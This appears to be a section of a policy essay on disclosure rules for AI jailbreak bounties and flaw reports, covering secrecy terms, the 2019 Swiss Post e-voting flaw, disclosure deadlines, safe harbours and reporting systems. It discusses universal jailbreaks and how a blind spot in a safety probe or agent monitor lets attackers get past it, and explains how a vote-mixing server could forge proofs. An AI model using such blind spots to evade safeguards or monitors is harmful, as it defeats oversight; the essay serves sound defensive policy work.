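The case for keeping the prompts and answers secret is strong. Anyone can copy a universal jailbreak, and the company may need weeks to retrain its safeguards. The answers may contain instructions for making a weapon. If the test questions leaked, the company would have to write new ones and could no longer compare results between rounds. Longpre and colleagues complain that people already post many jailbreaks on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly".

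Secrecy about findings and communications is harder to justify. Read literally, OpenAI's wording bars a winner from announcing that the safeguard failed, and a losing entrant from showing anyone how OpenAI explained its decision. Entrants therefore can't compare notes to work out whether the company applies its rules consistently. Anthropic has published papers on its early rounds, including the universal jailbreaks people found, but that was the company's choice.

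Other programmes have narrower disclosure restrictions. Anthropic says in the policy for its security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, that it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. However, researchers may not reveal even that a flaw exists until the company confirms in writing, and the policy sets no deadline for this confirmation. They may report similar flaws to other companies. In May 2026, Anthropic relaxed the rules of Project Glasswing, which gives partner organisations its Mythos model for security work. Partners previously had to keep findings inside the programme, but Quartz (2026) reports that they may now share them with regulators, open-source developers and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards.

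### Swiss Post's voting system

Swiss Post invited people to attack its new electronic voting system from 25 February to 24 March 2019, and offered up to 50,000 francs for manipulating votes without detection. The company claimed that the system was verifiable, meaning that observers could detect any change to the votes, even one made by someone inside Swiss Post. To see the source code, people had to register and agree not to publish a flaw until 45 days after their last exchange with the system's owners about it. Some researchers did not accept these terms.

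Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague had not accepted those terms. On 12 March, while the test was still running, they published *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* ("This is not a proof"), which showed that the claim was false. Other researchers found the same flaw independently.

The flaw was in the step that mixes the encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. The server that does the mixing has to prove that it changed nothing. As part of the proof it locks in certain numbers by publishing commitments, which in simplified form look like

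C = gᵐhʳ,

where m is the number and r is a random mask. This works only if nobody knows the exponent t for which g = hᵗ. Anyone who does know t can rewrite C as h to the power tm + r and then open it as a different number m′, using the mask r′ = r + t(m − m′). With t = 3, m = 5 and r = 2, the exponent is 17. The server can later claim that m was 4 and r was 5, which also gives 17. In Swiss Post's code, the server generated these values in a way that let it learn t. A dishonest server could therefore replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check.

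Swiss Post replied that an attacker would need control of its secured servers. That was true, but the verifiability claim was supposed to hold even against someone with that control. The company also said that the error was discovered in 2017 and that its supplier, Scytl, had not fully corrected it, but the public claim had remained in place since then.

Later that month the three researchers published a second flaw, in the proof that the system had decrypted the votes correctly. Related work exposed a weakness in the check that lets each voter confirm that their vote arrived intact. This weakness affected the older version that four cantons were already using. On 29 March Swiss Post withdrew the system from the national vote on 19 May.

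About 3,200 people registered for the official test. Swiss Post accepted 16 of their findings, all minor, and nobody won the top prize. A reader who saw only these results would have concluded that the system was strong.

Under the official terms, if the researchers had reported the first flaw on 12 March and exchanged no further messages, they could have published on 26 April. That is 23 days before the vote, when Swiss cantons are already sending out voting papers. Every further message would have restarted the 45-day wait. The terms weren't extreme by software standards, but they weren't tied to the date by which people needed to know whether the claim was true.

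### How long a deadline should be

Full secrecy gives attackers the least help, but it also gives the sponsor no reason to hurry. Immediate publication has the opposite effect. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise in which the reporter tells the sponsor first and publishes on an agreed date, whether or not the sponsor has acted.

Deadlines for disclosing software flaws are getting shorter. From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to repair a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the repair. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in November 2026, it publishes the details on day 90 in every case. Details of a flaw repaired on day 47 now come out on day 90 instead of day 77, while details of a flaw repaired on day 90 come out that day instead of on day 120. The limit is due to fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team has granted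 only five exceptions in 12 years, and records them publicly.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets similar limits for flaws the company finds in other people's software. From January 2027, the company aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and the rest after 45, or sooner if a fix comes out first. It then generally waits another 30 days before giving full technical details. Silvanovich thinks such a delay no longer works, because attackers with AI tools can work out a flaw from the fix almost at once. Correcting a claim also reveals its flaw to everyone, as when a company adds "except in answers that report someone else's lie."

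Outsiders can check whether a company has met a published deadline, which they can't do with a promise to respond promptly. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's own 90-day limit without publication, and another 168 that would reach it within 30 days. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions, so the ten late findings didn't necessarily violate it.

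Some developers still object to getting no notice before a flaw is disclosed. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lucas Holt accepts that someone else with an AI model could find a flaw in a small project, but points out that nobody else may be looking. Holt doesn't expect 90 days' notice, but writes that "a few would be nice".

### Publishing the fact without the method

A reporter can reveal that a claim has failed without explaining how. Project Zero has done something similar since July 2025. About a week after it reports a flaw to a vendor, it publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline, but withholds the technical details (Willis, 2025).

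Suppose, as an invented example, that people who rely on a false claim lose a total of $1,000 a day until they learn it is false, and that a published jailbreak does $20,000 of damage a day until the company repairs the safeguard, which takes 60 days. A flaw in a lie detector doesn't help attackers, but if nobody publishes it, the company still takes 60 days to correct its claim.

| What the reporter publishes | Cost for a jailbreak | Cost for a flawed lie detector |
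|---|---|---|
| Nothing until day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Everything on day 30 | $630,000 | $30,000 |
| Everything at once | $1,200,000 | $0 |
| The failure at once, the method on day 60 | $0, plus the cost of any hint | $0 |

The 30-day deadline looks bad for jailbreaks in the table because the costs are calculated as if the deadline doesn't speed up the repair. If the deadline made the company finish in 30 days, the cost would fall to $30,000. Without any deadline, the company might never repair the safeguard, and the cost of $1,000 a day would continue.

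A hint about a failure may help attackers more than it used to. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a security flaw from little more than a rumour of what it was about. In the example, announcing the failure at once is better than silence only if the announcement raises the chance that attackers have the method for the whole 60 days by less than 5 percentage points ($60,000 is 5% of $1,200,000).

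The notice should therefore be short. For a jailbreak, it could give the model version, the date, the claim, and the result, such as "one method got the model to answer all ten questions". It should leave out the type of method and the wording of the questions. Attackers would learn that a universal jailbreak exists, but most probably assume that already. A company that has advertised its safeguard as resistant to universal jailbreaks would have to withdraw that claim or say that it no longer applies to that version.

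### Legal protection and shared reports

People who test a system without an invitation may break its terms of service and risk a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Because a company might use its power over accounts to keep critics out, the paper also suggests letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers, or giving researchers a way to appeal against suspensions.

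A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a wider plan. Researchers would submit standard reports and follow shared rules of conduct. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes with a safe harbour, and a common system would pass reports to everyone affected.

Companies have adopted only part of this. In its security bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but the company alone decides who has acted in good faith, and the safe-harbour clause doesn't protect researchers' accounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of the company's models, even though the company welcomes reports of jailbreaks. A researcher could reasonably wonder whether the protection covers the testing that leads to such a report. HackerOne's policy records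 now include a field for a separate AI safe harbour, but it is blank in the record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy.

Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI in June 2026 as an attempt to build a common system for reporting AI flaws. Of the 12 existing channels they surveyed, three let reporters stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. They found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. A researcher with a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to fill in five different forms, and existing forms range from seven to 53 fields.

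FLARE-AI has six required fields and produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or send to any number of developers, security agencies and incident databases. It doesn't store reports by default, which avoids creating a single collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether people report more flaws or whether developers respond faster.

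About 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites in June 2026 to give important open-source software projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

FLARE-AI sends reports to organisations that can repair a system or record an incident. A bounty on claims would also need to inform customers, regulators and researchers who have cited a claim, because they are affected if it is false. A public register listing each claim, its current status and the date of any successful challenge would reach them without revealing a dangerous method.

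### Do interpretability flaws need secrecy?

Flaws in safety and interpretability claims usually don't help attackers. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT changed with the text, and nobody could use that result to attack anyone. Nor could anyone mount an attack by knowing that a circuit's score depends on the test settings, or that a lie detector's makers tried it on only 20 lies. Keeping such flaws secret protects the sponsor's reputation while other researchers go on building on the mistake.

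A short delay is still reasonable. In the earlier example, the claim had a one-in-three chance of being sound even after a first report, so the people who made the claim should have time to look for errors in the refutation. Two weeks would often be enough, since they don't have to repair anything. If they need longer to rerun an expensive experiment, the reporter could publish on time and mark the dispute as open.

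A few interpretability flaws do help attackers. If a company uses a probe to block dangerous requests, attackers can use a blind spot in the probe to get past the safeguard, so the reporter should treat it like a jailbreak. Suppose the probe misses most dangerous requests that look like questions about cooking. The reporter could announce at once that the probe catches 60% of dangerous requests instead of the advertised 95%, but withhold the detail about cooking until the company has retrained it. The same caution makes sense for a probe that monitors an AI agent, because someone trying to hijack the agent could also use the blind spot.

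Companies may also want to protect a private model's internals. A narrow agreement can cover the weights, activations and any trade secrets while leaving the reporter free to publish the claim, test, sample size and error rates. Reporters should ask for this agreement in writing before they start, because they have little left to bargain with once they have seen the activations.
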